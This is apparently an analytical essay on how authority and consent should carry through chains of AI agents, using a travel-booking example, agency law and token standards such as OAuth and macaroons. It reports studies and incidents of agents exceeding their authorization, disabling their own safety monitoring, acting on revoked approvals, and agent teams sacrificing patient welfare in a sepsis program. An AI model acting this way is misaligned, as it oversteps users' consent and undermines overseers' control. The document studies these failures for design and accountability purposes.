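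| Conditional | "Only use agents that run in the EU" | It may act only if it runs in the EU |
| Depth-bounded, one handover | "You may call another agent, but it may not call any more" | It may not take part |

If $K$ is the number of further handovers that Mara permits after giving the planner her request, agent $i$ may act only if

$$i \leq K+1 .$$

With $K=0$, only the planner may act. With $K=1$, the booking agent may also act, and with $K=2$, so may the payment agent. If Mara had set $K=1$, a 300-euro payment by the payment agent would exceed her consent even though she had allowed 400 euros. A caller ceiling can enforce the same limit, but only if each grant includes the depth number as well as the spending limit.

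Full delegation sets $A_0 = H_0$, everything Mara has the right to do, so the agent can again access her savings. An agent therefore shouldn't infer full delegation from a casual "just handle it".

Few people will specify any of this, and asking about every handover would be tiresome. Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues (2026), in *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI*, point out that cookie banners taught people to click through consent requests without thinking. But they warn that consent without a clear scope can expand indefinitely and involve people with parties they never meant to authorize. One option they describe is to ask only when an agent departs from what the user would expect. For delegation, that could mean an agent uses subagents within one product without asking, but asks before sending personal data or money to another company's agent.

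### "Sort out my trip"

If Mara says only "sort out my trip", she may have no sum in mind, and then the intention account gives no figure for the origin ceiling. Her past bookings and the purpose of the trip might support a range of hotel prices, but not an exact maximum.

*Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes this as normal, since users rarely list what is off-limits and agents have to infer it. Agents follow written limits better. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a review of the field, removing an explicit statement of scope from the prompt raised the rate of unrequested actions in Claude Code from 0.0 to 17.1 percent.

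Zhang and colleagues tested four models on 286 tasks drawn from or modeled on real cases in which agents had exceeded their instructions. Each task could be completed properly but put pressure on the agent to do something the user hadn't authorized. The agents did so in 19.2 percent of 6,864 runs. The rate was nearly the same at low reasoning effort (19.3 percent) and high effort (19.1 percent). In matched pairs of tasks, ordinary pressures caused more violations than malicious instructions did (23.5 percent versus 17.6 percent). The rate in everyday use could be lower, since the tasks came from known failures, but the test may also have missed some violations because it counted only those listed for each task.

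The caller ceiling is most useful when the request is vague, such as Mara's "sort out my trip". The planner has talked to Mara and can see her calendar and earlier trips. It sets a limit of 350 euros for the hotel and grants that to the booking agent, which passes the limit on to the payment agent. If the payment agent applied the origin ceiling directly, it would have to guess a figure from less information than the planner had. The 350 euros in its caller's grant is probably its best evidence of what Mara agreed to, and a written limit is also easier to follow.

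Similarly, the Restatement requires agents to follow lawful instructions from people the principal has designated. Mara has arguably designated the planner to fill in the details by giving it the whole job.

The planner's figure is still evidence of her consent and can't replace it. If Mara had said "sort out my trip, but no hotel over 400 euros", a grant of 4,000 would count for nothing. Let $W$ be everything that her words could reasonably cover. The payment agent should then stay within

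$$W \cap G_2 .$$

This is the combined ceiling with $W$ in place of $A_0$. If the request is vague, $W$ is large and nearly all the limits come from the caller's grant. A precise request makes $W$ small enough to also exclude permissions that callers grant by mistake.

For the same reason, Mara's consent covers a planner that limits its subagent to 250 euros. She asked for a hotel and gave permission to spend up to 400 euros, so the planner doesn't have to allow the full amount.

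An agent can also infer permission it was never given. In October 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which agents took routine coding instructions as permission to weaken safety monitoring, which nobody had approved. According to ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026), the agents had considered whether to preserve the safeguards. One agent applied an instruction about an earlier step to something quite different. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation.

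Two incidents can't show how common this is, but they do show that an agent can have a genuine instruction, think about its limits and still get them wrong. In a delegation chain, the agent could then pass its mistake on as a permission. If the planner wrongly concludes that Mara has allowed access to her bank records, the booking agent receives the permission without the doubtful reasoning behind it. The caller's grant is good evidence of consent for filling in a hotel price, but an agent should switch off a safeguard or open a new category of private data only when the person's own words clearly cover it.

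Asking the user may help agents stay within their authorization. In Zhang and colleagues' test, agents that consulted the user before finishing exceeded their authorization in 14.0 percent of runs, compared with 21.6 percent for agents that did not. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for model, software, reasoning effort and type of task, but asking may not have caused it, since agents that ask may be more careful anyway. The simulated user was also always available, whereas a payment agent two handovers below the planner may have no way to reach Mara.

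### Helpful actions that nobody requested

Suppose Mara asks the planner to arrange her whole trip, and the planner tells the booking agent to find a hotel. The booking agent notices that her train arrives after the hotel's reception closes, so it has a subagent move her to an earlier train at no cost. Mara would probably be pleased.

The new ticket is arguably within the origin ceiling because it's part of the trip, but it exceeds the caller ceiling because the planner's grant covered only a hotel. The planner may have chosen the later train to let Mara attend a meeting, so the booking agent should report the problem and let the planner decide. If Mara had asked only for a hotel, changing the train would exceed both ceilings, however useful it was.

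An agent doesn't have a human's consent just because she would have given it. *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using a general-purpose agent, found that participants often rated the result as good but regretted that the agent had acted without authorization. This "delegation regret", as the researchers call it, was strongest when the agent sent email. One participant who had started the sending still expected the agent to pause before the irreversible step. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) gives a reason to take such complaints seriously. Users lend agents their own powers, so an agent that exceeds what they delegated violates that relationship, even when it does good work.

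A user may approve an action only after the agent has taken it. The scoring guide in *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) counts extra work as authorized if the user explicitly approves it during the session. It also scores extra work more leniently if the agent discloses it and the user can easily undo it. That seems right for judging an agent's conduct, but on Dougherty's principle an action is within the scope of consent only if the person consented by the time it happened. If Mara thanks the booking agent for the new ticket, she may be accepting the change of train without having consented beforehand, and the subagent still needed permission when it made the change.

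### Withdrawing consent while agents are working

Mara cancels her trip at noon. The planner stops at once, but the cancellation takes five minutes to reach the payment agent, which pays for the hotel at 12:03.

Dougherty and Ichikawa both hold that consent can end before the other party understands that it has ended, so the payment was made without Mara's consent. Under the Restatement, however, revocation takes effect only when the agent has notice of it, so a human payment agent would still have had authority at 12:03. That rule is fair to agents who couldn't have known, but a ceiling is meant to prevent the payment, so noon is the better cutoff for it. The payment agent can apply that cutoff by checking Mara's own grant just before it pays.

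Under the Restatement, authority also ends without a message when circumstances should lead the agent to conclude that the principal would no longer agree. If Mara is traveling to a conference and the organizers cancel it, an agent that sees their email should stop and ask her. In a chain, that agent will probably be the planner, so it has to tell the others.

Stopping every action immediately can be harmful too. If the hotel allows free cancellation until one o'clock, somebody needs to cancel the room. The UNIDROIT Principles, a model set of rules for international contracts, address this problem. As UNILEX's *Selected Cases by Article & Issues* sets them out, agents whose authority has ended may still do what is necessary to prevent harm to the principal's interests. So if Mara withdraws at time $\tau$, the origin ceiling could become

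$$A_0(t) = P \quad \text{for } t \geq \tau ,$$

where $P$ contains only protective steps such as canceling the room. Rebooking it for another week isn't in $P$. Mara should also be able to forbid the protective steps, in case she wants to handle the cancellation herself.

Some effects are permanent. Jenkins and colleagues describe an agent that gives a user's address to one restaurant, fails to get a table and moves on to another. The first restaurant still has the address, whatever the user decides afterward. Waiting to share the address until a booking is likely to succeed would protect the user better than any rule about withdrawing consent.

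### Two people behind one request

Mara and her friend Lea ask the same planner to find them a holiday apartment. Mara allows it to spend 400 euros of her money, and Lea allows 300 of hers. Lea also lets it read her calendar, but Mara doesn't.

As with the travel company's contribution to Mara's hotel, allowing only what both have authorized would block the payment. If the planner may do anything either has authorized, it must track whose authority it's using. If the caller ceiling records only the planner's total of 700 euros, the booking agent could charge all 700 to Mara.

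A better rule separates what an action takes from each person. If action $a$ takes $a_M$ from Mara and $a_L$ from Lea, and they authorized $A_M$ and $A_L$, then

$$a \text{ is within the origin ceiling} \iff a_M \in A_M \ \text{ and } \ a_L \in A_L .$$

A 700-euro apartment is acceptable if Mara pays 400 and Lea pays 300, but not if they split it equally, because Lea would then pay 350. The same rule would let the travel company add its 100 euros to Mara's hotel budget.

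Information is harder to divide. If the planner rules out the second week of June because of Lea's calendar, Mara can work out that Lea is busy then. Lea agreed to let the planner read her calendar, but that agreement doesn't determine what the planner may reveal to Mara.

Some decisions, such as which apartment to take, also need agreement from both. *Overlaying Governance* calls this group delegation, in which a grant is valid only if several people, or a required number of them, approve it. Group delegation still leaves out people who never joined the conversation. Jenkins and colleagues ask whose consent should govern effects on bystanders, such as a friend whose address the planner finds in Mara's email.

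### A scheduled job with nobody present

In January, Mara tells an agent to buy her a train ticket to Hamburg every month for up to 80 euros. In November, a scheduler starts the job and calls a booking agent. Nobody asks for anything that day, but the chain of calls still has a human origin because the scheduler is carrying out Mara's January request.

Mara's consent lasts until she revokes it, but the evidence for it weakens over time. If she changed jobs in September and hasn't used a ticket since, the agent should probably conclude that she no longer wants them. Asking her would resolve the doubt, but the job runs at night and the ticket may sell out before she answers. An expiry date on her request would help. In *Overlaying Governance*, an agent's access ends automatically when the delegation's time limit passes. Under that rule, Mara would have to renew her request occasionally.

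The scheduler's own credentials may cover hundreds of jobs, but they don't expand what she consented to. If an employee sets up a scheduled job for a company and then leaves, it makes more sense to treat the company as the origin. The employee was using the company's authority, so somebody else in the company should review the job and take responsibility for it.

### The company that deploys an agent and the customer who uses it

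The travel company built the planner, chose its tools and gave it access to the booking system. Mara is the originating human in the ordinary sense, because she typed the request that started the chain, but the planner also needs authority from the company.

According to *Delegation Rights* (2026), account holders may let an agent use the rights they already have, but delegation doesn't give them new rights on the platform. If Mara's account doesn't entitle her to waive a cancellation fee, her agent can't waive it for her. Likewise, running the planner doesn't entitle the company to spend her money. Even when one organization governs every agent, which *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* calls singular governance, its control over the agents isn't the customer's consent.

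The rule for Mara and Lea therefore works here too. The company authorizes the use of its systems and funds, and Mara authorizes the use of her money and data. The planner needs both authorizations to book her a room. The company can also limit its own service, for example by offering only hotels it has contracts with, as long as Mara can see that the choice is limited.

The problem is harder when a company quietly tells the planner to favor hotels that pay the company a commission. Mara may approve a 380-euro room because she thinks the planner chose it for her. Under the Restatement, agents who act for both sides of a transaction must tell each side that they also act for the other, along with any facts that would reasonably affect its judgment. By that standard, her approval of the price isn't enough, and the planner should tell her about the commission before she accepts the room.

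## Which limit keeps someone accountable

Suppose the planner misreports Mara's limit and the payment agent pays 4,000 euros for a hotel room. Mara will want to know who authorized the payment, who will refund her, and why nobody stopped it. People use "accountability" for all three, but a system can provide one without the others. A bank may have a complete log of a payment that nobody will refund, and a travel company may refund the money without finding out which agent changed the figure. Neither the log nor the refund would have prevented the payment.

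Traceability means being able to reconstruct who authorized an act. Answerability means a person or company has to remedy any harm from the act. Prevention means someone can stop the act in time.

### Reconstructing who authorized an act

The Decentralized Identity Foundation argues that the basis of an agent's authority becomes unclear if nobody can trace the chain from that agent back to the original principal. It assumes that automated systems don't generate authority of their own. A log that covers only a payment agent and the agent that called it therefore omits the original principal, who granted the authority. The foundation recommends recording both each act and its basis, including what authority the agent claimed and where in the chain the decision to act occurred.

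Ordinary logs often don't record who requested an action. In an example from Bucci and colleagues, Alice lets Bob read one of her files, and Bob asks her to give Carol access too. The log shows that Alice added Carol but not that Bob asked her to. If Carol misuses the file and Alice doesn't know her, Alice has nobody to hold responsible.

Shared credentials cause a similar problem. If you lend a friend your personal entry code for a nightclub, the club can't tell which of you came in. Bucci and colleagues call this impersonation and distinguish it from delegation, where each person's access can be traced and revoked separately. Letting subagents inherit their caller's credentials is closer to impersonation, unless the platform keeps its own record of which agent did what.

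Banning further delegation can make the log less accurate. An agent that isn't allowed to delegate may share its password with a helper or relay the helper's requests as its own, and the log then names the wrong agent. Bucci and colleagues therefore consider such bans a mistake. If Mara limits the number of handovers, she could end up with just as many agents and a less accurate log.

The caller ceiling lets people trace an act one link at a time. Suppose Alice delegates to Bob, Bob to Carol and Carol to Dave. If Dave misuses the access, Carol holds him responsible, Bob holds Carol responsible, and Alice holds Bob responsible without needing to know who Dave is. In Mara's case, the bank got the 4,000 figure from the travel site, which got it from the planner on her phone. The phone company can then find the 400 in the original conversation, if all three companies kept records and are willing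 to share them.

Under the origin ceiling, the bank has to see evidence of Mara's limit before it pays, so every payment comes with a link to her. But knowing the limit at the start doesn't show where the figure changed. In the notation used earlier, the faulty handover is the first one for which

$$G_i \not\subseteq G_{i-1} .$$

Here $i=2$, because the planner held 400 and granted the booking agent 4,000. An investigator needs the grants in the middle of the chain to find this out. A system that enforces the combined ceiling has to keep those grants as well as the original request, so it leaves the best record.

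The Decentralized Identity Foundation warns that a series of components can each stay within their authority and still produce a result that none was designed to produce. In that case no handover is faulty, and a complete record would show how the result came about without identifying anyone who broke a rule.

### Who answers for a subagent in agency law

Human agents have long delegated work, so the law has rules about who is responsible for the result. Under section 3.15 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a subagent acts for both the appointing agent and the principal, and the appointing agent is responsible to the principal for the subagent's conduct. If a US homeowner's broker appoints a second broker, the homeowner can hold the first broker responsible, and the second broker owes duties to both the homeowner and the first broker. This is the human arrangement most like the combined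 ceiling.

In English law, the principal usually has no contract with the subagent. The standard example is *Calico Printers' Association v Barclays Bank* (1931). A seller of cotton goods told Barclays to have them insured if the buyer in Beirut didn't take them. Barclays passed the job to another bank, which failed to insure the goods, and a fire destroyed them. The seller had no contract with the second bank and couldn't recover from it. Barclays would have been liable for the second bank's failure, but a clause in its own terms protected it, so the seller bore the loss even though it knew which bank had made the mistake.

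Limiting a subagent by its caller's authority does not reliably keep someone accountable, because responsibility passes from one link in the chain to the next, and a single company that has excluded its liability can interrupt it.

lawwire.in's *Sub-agents (Section 190 – 195)* defines a sub-agent under India's Contract Act of 1872 as someone whom the original agent employs and controls. An agent who has undertaken to do a job personally can't hand it to a sub-agent unless trade custom allows it or the nature of the job requires it. Under *Section 192 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872*, a properly appointed sub-agent's acts bind the principal toward outsiders. The agent answers to the principal for those acts, and the sub-agent answers only to the agent, except in cases of fraud or "wilful wrong".

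If an agent appoints a sub-agent without authority, *Section 193. Agent's responsibility for sub-agent appointed without authority* makes the agent responsible for the sub-agent's acts, both to the principal and to third parties. The principal isn't bound by those acts.

The Act treats a person differently if the principal authorized the agent to name them for the job. In an illustration to *Section 194 of The Indian Contract Act, 1872*, a landowner tells a solicitor to sell an estate by auction and to employ an auctioneer. The auctioneer the solicitor names is the landowner's agent, not the solicitor's sub-agent. Lawyers call such a person a substituted agent. Under section 195, the solicitor must choose the auctioneer with ordinary care, and a solicitor who does so isn't responsible for the auctioneer's mistakes.

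| Legal rule | To whom the last agent answers | Closest ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Restatement, section 3.15 | The appointing agent and the principal | Combined |
| Usual English position | The appointing agent | Caller |
| Indian sub-agent | The appointing agent, and also the principal for fraud or wilful wrong | Caller, with an exception |
| Indian substituted agent | The principal | Origin |

These rules only loosely match a ceiling, because they determine who answers for a loss, while a ceiling determines what a subagent may do. But the Indian distinction is useful for AI agents. If Mara asks the planner to book a hotel and the planner calls a booking agent for help, the booking agent resembles a sub-agent, and the planner's company should answer for it. If she asks the planner to find her a good travel service and let that service make the booking, the booking agent resembles a substituted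 agent. The planner's company then has to choose the service sensibly, but the travel company answers to Mara. The same software could be in either position, depending on what she asked for.

### An agent that nobody can sue

The analogy with human agents fails when somebody has to pay, because an AI agent has no money of its own and Mara can't sue it. It may not count as an agent in the legal sense, because the American Law Institute defines agency as a relationship between persons in which both sides assent.

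*The Start Button Problem* (2025) raises a similar doubt about responsibility. In traditional delegation, responsibility for the task passes to the delegate, who is expected to accept or acknowledge it. Pressing a start button seems more like activating a machine. On that view, Mara transfers no responsibility to the planner by telling it to book a hotel.

Bucci and colleagues reach the same result for more practical reasons. They argue that an AI agent that exists for minutes or seconds can never be the responsible party. If someone rear-ends your car, you want to know who was driving, and the vehicle identification number is little help. The responsible party might be whoever gave the agent its task, or a company that provided the agent or its model. Since nobody can effectively punish an AI agent, they see almost no benefit in tracing responsibility to it.

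The Indian exception for fraud or wilful wrong is also hard to apply. If the payment agent knowingly misreports a limit, a court would have to decide whether software can act wilfully or only the company behind it can.

This weakens one of the main claims for the caller ceiling, that it gives every step a nearby party who must answer for it. The nearby agent may not belong to a separate party. Mara's chain involves a phone company, a travel site and a bank, so each company has a business partner to complain to. If a single company ran all three agents, only that company would be answerable, however long the chain was. If Mara ran the planner on her own laptop, using a free model with no warranty, she might be answerable for its mistakes herself.

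Companies are sometimes held liable for their software. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) discusses a case in which Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its online chatbot. A Canadian tribunal rejected the argument because the chatbot was part of the airline's digital infrastructure.

*Intelligent AI Delegation*, by researchers at Google DeepMind, proposes a system much like the English one. It treats delegation as a transfer of responsibility and accountability along with authority. If A delegates to B, and B delegates to C, A has no contract with C. B has to check C's work and answer to A for it, even if C is at fault, but can then seek compensation from C. B also sends A signed reports on C's work, which A uses to check how well B supervises C.

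The proposal partly solves the problem of agents with no money by requiring a deposit. The agent that takes on a task puts money in escrow before starting, and a panel can award that money to the other side if it upholds a complaint. The person or company behind the agent will have to supply the deposit.

In a long chain, even this may leave what *Intelligent AI Delegation* calls an "accountability vacuum", because a user can't reasonably audit a subagent many steps away. The paper proposes a "liability firebreak", which requires an agent at set points in the chain to either accept full liability for everything further down or stop and ask the human for updated authority. This choice is much like the one between the two ceilings. Accepting liability gives Mara someone closer to her in the chain to claim against, while asking her again returns the decision to her as the originating human.

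An AI agent can accept liability only in the sense that a company has agreed to it in advance. Mara should therefore check the company's terms. A clause like the one that protected Barclays would make the firebreak useless to her.

### Blaming the person who started the chain

The origin ceiling connects every act to the person who made the first request, so that person may get the blame for all of them. Bucci and colleagues think it "doesn't seem fair" to hold the first prompter responsible, since an agent can do something unsavory while carrying out an innocuous request. *Intelligent AI Delegation* warns against creating a "moral crumple zone", in which a person without meaningful control is included in the chain merely to absorb liability. A travel company could do this to Mara by having her tick a box to approve "all actions necessary for your trip".

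But a limit on what agents may do doesn't have to determine who is to blame. When the payment agent pays 4,000 euros, the record of Mara's 400-euro limit is her best defense. Without that record, the bank and the travel site can both show that they followed the grants they received, and Mara has to argue with the phone company about what she said.

The danger is greater when the act is within her authorization. Suppose she says only "sort out my trip", and her agents make a nonrefundable booking at a hotel that turns out not to exist. Her request covers booking a hotel, so checking the booking against it would reveal no problem. But she didn't choose the hotel and couldn't have foreseen the fraud. A fairer rule would hold her responsible for the consequences she could reasonably have foreseen, and hold the companies whose agents made the choices responsible for the rest. Applying that rule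 requires records of what information the intermediate agents had and what they chose, which the original request doesn't contain.

The law can also bind people to things they never authorized. South and colleagues explain that under the doctrine of apparent authority, a principal can be responsible for an agent's act if a reasonable outsider would think the agent had authority for it, and the outsider doesn't have to investigate every claim. If a well-known travel app books a 600-euro room in Mara's name, the hotel might be able to hold her to the price even though her limit was 400. She would then have to recover the money from the company whose agent exceeded the limit.

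South and colleagues propose authenticated delegation partly to reduce this kind of uncertainty. With it, outsiders could verify that they are dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that it has permission for the action. If the hotel can easily check Mara's 400-euro limit, it will have trouble arguing that it reasonably believed she had agreed to 600. Making the origin ceiling visible to outsiders is worthwhile because it brings what Mara might have to pay closer to what she allowed.

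The proposal is less clear about who must confirm the limits when one agent calls another. In one example, a project management agent requests financial data from an accounting agent. The accounting agent replies with a precise interpretation of what it may read, and either the user or the project management agent approves it. The user's approval would protect the user from a caller's mistake, but the caller's approval might not, since Mara's planner could approve its own figure of 4,000.

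Letting outsiders identify the originating human also has drawbacks. *Position: AI Agents Need Authenticated Delegation* (2025), a later version of the same proposal, acknowledges concerns that it could slow adoption and give large identity providers more power and data about people. Tracing responsibility one link at a time keeps the caller ceiling's privacy advantage, because Mara's bank can complain to the travel site without learning who she is. The travel site can also keep its suppliers confidential.

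Another approach puts the loss on whoever failed to catch the mistake. South and colleagues point to a version of this rule in the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which 49 US states have adopted. If two parties agree on a procedure for detecting errors and one of them doesn't follow it, the other may be able to avoid the consequences of an error that the procedure would have caught. Suppose the phone company and the travel site agree to compare every spending limit with the customer's original request. If the travel site skips the comparison, it's reasonable for the site to bear the loss. This rule gives companies a reason to prevent mistakes as well as record them.

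### Having someone who can stop the act

According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, records of who delegated what to whom support authorization decisions, but services enforce the limits. The Decentralized Identity Foundation wants systems to refuse any action when they can't verify that someone authorized it, and wants people to be able to halt agents that are already working. It accepts that people can't review every action at machine speed, so they mostly have to exercise control by setting limits beforehand.

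*Provable Authority* (2026) describes a system that uses the same record for both prevention and tracing. Before an agent's transaction goes through, the system checks the agent's authority against the organization's record, which also governs its human staff. It reserves the amount against both the per-transaction limit and the running total, and only then issues a single-use permission. An excessive payment fails at this point, and an auditor can later see which version of the record allowed a successful payment.

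The origin ceiling suits this kind of prevention because Mara's 400-euro limit can block a payment while she is asleep. A calling agent can see a subagent's work and react within seconds, but it may not do so. *Intelligent AI Delegation* raises the concern that agents in a long chain will pass on any request that doesn't clearly violate a rule, without considering whether it makes sense.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) tested how well agents take responsibility for the result when they share the work. It compared single agents with teams of one project manager and eight coders, using five of Anthropic's Claude models. Every agent in a team ran on the same model. The manager could read the files but not edit them. It divided the job into eight parts, one for each coder, and the coders had no direct contact with one another.

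One job was to write a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The agents had 400 patient records to work from, and the researchers tested the finished program on another 100 patients, 28 of whom had sepsis. The instructions were to catch at least 95 percent of sepsis cases and to keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500. Catching 95 percent of cases meant treating at least 27 of the sepsis patients, which would bring the average cost to $1,445 even if the program treated nobody else, so the agents had to decide which goal to sacrifice.

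Teams tended to sacrifice patient welfare. With Claude Mythos Preview, the most capable model in the study, the share of sepsis cases caught was about 59 percentage points lower for the teams' programs than for the single agents' programs. The gap was 36 points for Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second job, building a news recommender that was supposed to avoid misinformation, the gap was 3 points for Mythos Preview and 12 to 17 for the other models. A good result from a single agent, or from a team on a different job, therefore does not reliably predict what a team will do.

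The researchers suspected diffusion of responsibility, the tendency of people in a group to leave a problem to someone else. They had another model read the transcripts and note whether any agent had tested the whole program, noticed the harm, or tried to fix it. Across the five models, single agents beat teams on the sepsis job by 24.1 points. Adjusting for those three behaviors reduced the gap to 3.9 points, so they accounted for 84 percent of it. On the news job, they accounted for 16 percent, which wasn't statistically significant.

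The 84 percent figure doesn't prove causation, because the researchers randomly assigned the team structures but could only observe the behaviors. The model that read the transcripts also had access to each run's outcome, which could have biased its findings, although it had to support each one with a quotation.

They then tried several remedies. In one, a coder became the safety lead, responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. In another, the manager wrote a safety document for everyone before dividing up the work. The table gives the average improvement over an ordinary team in percentage points, with single agents for comparison.

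| Arrangement | Sepsis job | News job |
|---|---|---|
| Safety lead | 26.4 | 1.5 |
| Safety document | 15.2 | 5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | 31.8 | 8.5 |
| Group chat | 12.5 | 4.3 |
| Single agent | 24.1 | 12.4 |

The lead and the document together were the most reliable remedy. They brought the teams roughly level with single agents on the sepsis job and closed most of the gap on the news job. The lead seems to have helped on the sepsis job by getting agents to test and fix the program. The document didn't change those behaviors much, and the researchers think it made the coders more cautious in their own parts.

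Having agents review one another's work didn't reliably help, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. Neither did telling every coder that it was personally responsible for the safety of the whole program. In one version, coders had to take any safety concern to the manager, who was responsible for deciding what to do, and that didn't reliably close the gap either. This result is a bigger problem for the caller ceiling, because each coder had a nearby party in charge. Reporting upward doesn't help when a coder never runs the whole program and so has no concern to report.

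The experiment shows a risk in dividing authority finely, although it didn't compare ceilings, and a manager agent can't pay damages as a company can. A coder that sticks to its own part of the program is doing what it was told, which Srinivasan and colleagues regard as sensible behavior taken by itself. But if every subagent has a narrow grant and none is authorized to fix the whole program, each can obey its ceiling while the program misses most of the sepsis cases.

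Both ceilings allow a safety lead, as long as somebody grants it enough authority. The manager in the experiment couldn't edit files itself, so under a caller ceiling it could appoint a lead only if the manager's authority included having others change files. Under an origin ceiling, the human's request would have to cover changes to the whole program, as a request to build it presumably does.

Mara's chain could include a similar agent, with permission to pause any booking but not to make one. In a separate test on consulting proposals, Srinivasan and colleagues placed an ethics lead outside the normal chain of delegation and gave it authority over the team. With Opus 4.1, the team's proposals scored better on ethics than a single agent's. Mara's checking agent would need the same independence, and it would have to get her spending limit from her own request, because if it relied on the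 planner's figure, it would let the 4,000-euro payment through.

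## What a subagent must know about where the chain began

An agent that checks Mara's bookings independently has to learn her 400-euro limit without relying on the planner. It needs more information than an agent that only checks its caller, but it doesn't need to know who Mara is or what she said.

### The facts each rule depends on

To apply the caller ceiling, the payment agent needs to know which agent is calling and what authority that agent holds for this task. The caller's identity isn't enough, because a genuine agent can still lack authority for a particular request.

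To apply the origin ceiling, the payment agent needs the scope that Mara authorized, evidence that this request came from her authorization, and a way to check that it still holds. The combined ceiling requires all five facts.

| What the payment agent knows | Which ceiling needs it | A mistake it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Who is calling | Caller | An outsider poses as the booking agent |
| What the caller holds for this task | Caller | The payment exceeds the 250 euros that the planner passed on |
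| What the human authorized | Origin | The planner turns 400 into 4,000 |
| That this request arose from that authorization | Origin | The booking agent spends Jonas's money on Mara's room |
| That the authorization still holds | Origin | The payment goes out after Mara cancels |

Proof-of-Continuity makes the link between request and authorization a separate condition. That link has to be specific, because a bare statement that somebody allowed 400 euros for a hotel could accompany any number of bookings. In *Deny Without Disabling* (2026), a permission therefore covers a particular object, operation, destination and acting agent under a particular version of the policy.

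Agents often don't check that an approval still holds before acting on it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) tests what agents do when someone revokes an approval they have already seen. When nothing signaled the change, all five models tested mostly went ahead anyway, even where they could have discovered it with their own tools for reading data. Two popular toolkits for building agents, LangChain and the OpenHands SDK, also carry out an approved call without rechecking the approval.

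Mara's name isn't in the table. The payment agent has to know that somebody entitled to spend from this account allowed up to 400 euros for this hotel, but it doesn't have to know who that person is. Her bank already knows whose account it is debiting, but the booking agent doesn't have to.

### Actor claims in OAuth token exchange

OAuth is a widely used family of standards that lets a program act on someone's account without their password. The program presents a token containing "claims", which are labeled entries recording details such as whom the token is about, when it expires and what it permits. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) standard *OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (RFC 8693, 2020) lets a program swap one token for another as a task moves between services.

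The standard defines an actor claim for cases where one party acts for another. If the booking agent calls the payment agent, the token could list Mara as the subject and the booking agent as the current actor. A second actor claim, nested inside the first, could identify the planner. A longer chain would have more nested claims, with the earliest actor innermost.

Under the standard, the payment agent may not use this record to check the whole chain. When deciding whether to allow an action, the recipient must consider only the token's top-level claims and the current actor. Earlier actors are "informational only". The payment agent can therefore take into account Mara, the token's scope, its expiry time and the booking agent, but it can't use distrust of the planner as a reason to refuse a payment.

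The nested claims wouldn't reveal the planner's mistake anyway, because an actor claim contains only identity information. It records that the planner took part, but not that the planner received 400 euros and passed on 4,000.

The token's scope, a list of short text labels, therefore determines whether the token supports an origin ceiling. If the issuing server uses a label meaning "one hotel payment, at most 400 euros", the payment agent has a good approximation of $A_0$. If the label is "payments", the token is closer to $H_0$, everything Mara has the right to do. The standard recommends a restricted scope and a short lifetime but leaves the content of the labels to whoever runs the server.

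*Cryptographically Verifiable Actor Chains for OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange* (Prasad, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard meant to fill part of this gap, with rules for preserving, extending and validating the path of actors across successive exchanges. A verified path would help the payment agent establish the link to Mara's request, but the agent would still need to get her spending limit from the scope.

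### A signed record that travels with the task

*HDP* (Dalugoda, 2026), short for Human Delegation Provenance, describes a token designed to carry the human's authorization itself. When a person authorizes a task, an issuer creates a token with the person's identifier, an expiry time, the current session and a scope. The scope includes a plain-language statement of intent, the sensitivity of the data, and whether agents may use the network or store anything. It can also list the permitted tools and cap the number of handovers.

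The issuer signs all this with a private key. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, but only someone with the private key can produce it. Each agent that passes the task on then adds an entry describing what it is doing, known as a hop. If $R$ is the original record and $h_i$ is hop $i$ including its signature, the signatures are

$$\sigma_0=\mathrm{Sign}(R), \qquad \sigma_n=\mathrm{Sign}(\sigma_0,h_1,\dots,h_{n-1},h'_n),$$

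where $h'_n$ is the new hop before anyone has signed it. Since each signature covers everything before it, changing or removing an earlier hop invalidates the later ones.

The payment agent can check the token without contacting anyone. It needs the issuer's public key, the session identifier and the time. Dalugoda estimates that a token with a chain of ten hops is about four to eight kilobytes and that verifying the chain takes less than two milliseconds.

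Checking tokens offline makes them hard to cancel. HDP has no registry of revoked tokens and relies on session binding and expiry, which defaults to 24 hours. If Mara cancels at noon, a token from that morning can still pass every check in the same session that evening. Dalugoda recommends lifetimes of minutes for sensitive uses. The rival Intent Provenance Protocol has agents check a central registry before every action, which would catch Mara's cancellation sooner but requires a connection.

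HDP also records the scope without enforcing it, and none of its listed scope fields holds an amount of money. Mara's 400 euros would have to go in the plain-language statement, so the payment agent or another program would need to interpret that text before it could refuse a payment of 4,000. If an agent adds a genuine hop with a misleading description of its plans, the signatures won't reveal the deception.

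The token is therefore good evidence of what somebody recorded at the start. It gives the payment agent the first two facts it needs for an origin ceiling and a weak version of the third.

### Credentials that later holders can only restrict

A credential can also carry the limit in a way that lets agents tighten it but not loosen it. Macaroons, a type of token from 2014, do this with a keyed checksum called an HMAC. Computing the checksum requires a secret key, which nobody can feasibly recover from the checksum.

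Suppose Mara's bank issues a macaroon for her card. The bank keeps a secret key $K$ and seals the token's identifier. Anyone who holds the token can then add a restriction $c$, using the old seal as the key for the new one:

$$s_0=\mathrm{HMAC}_K(\text{identifier}), \qquad s_{i+1}=\mathrm{HMAC}_{s_i}(c_{i+1}).$$

1. The bank adds "one hotel, at most 400 euros" at Mara's request and gives the planner the token with seal $s_1$.
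2. The planner adds "at most 250 euros" and passes on the token with seal $s_2$.
3. The booking agent can add the hotel's name, but it can't remove the planner's restriction, because it never had $s_1$.
4. The bank recomputes every seal from $K$ and allows the payment only if it meets all the restrictions.

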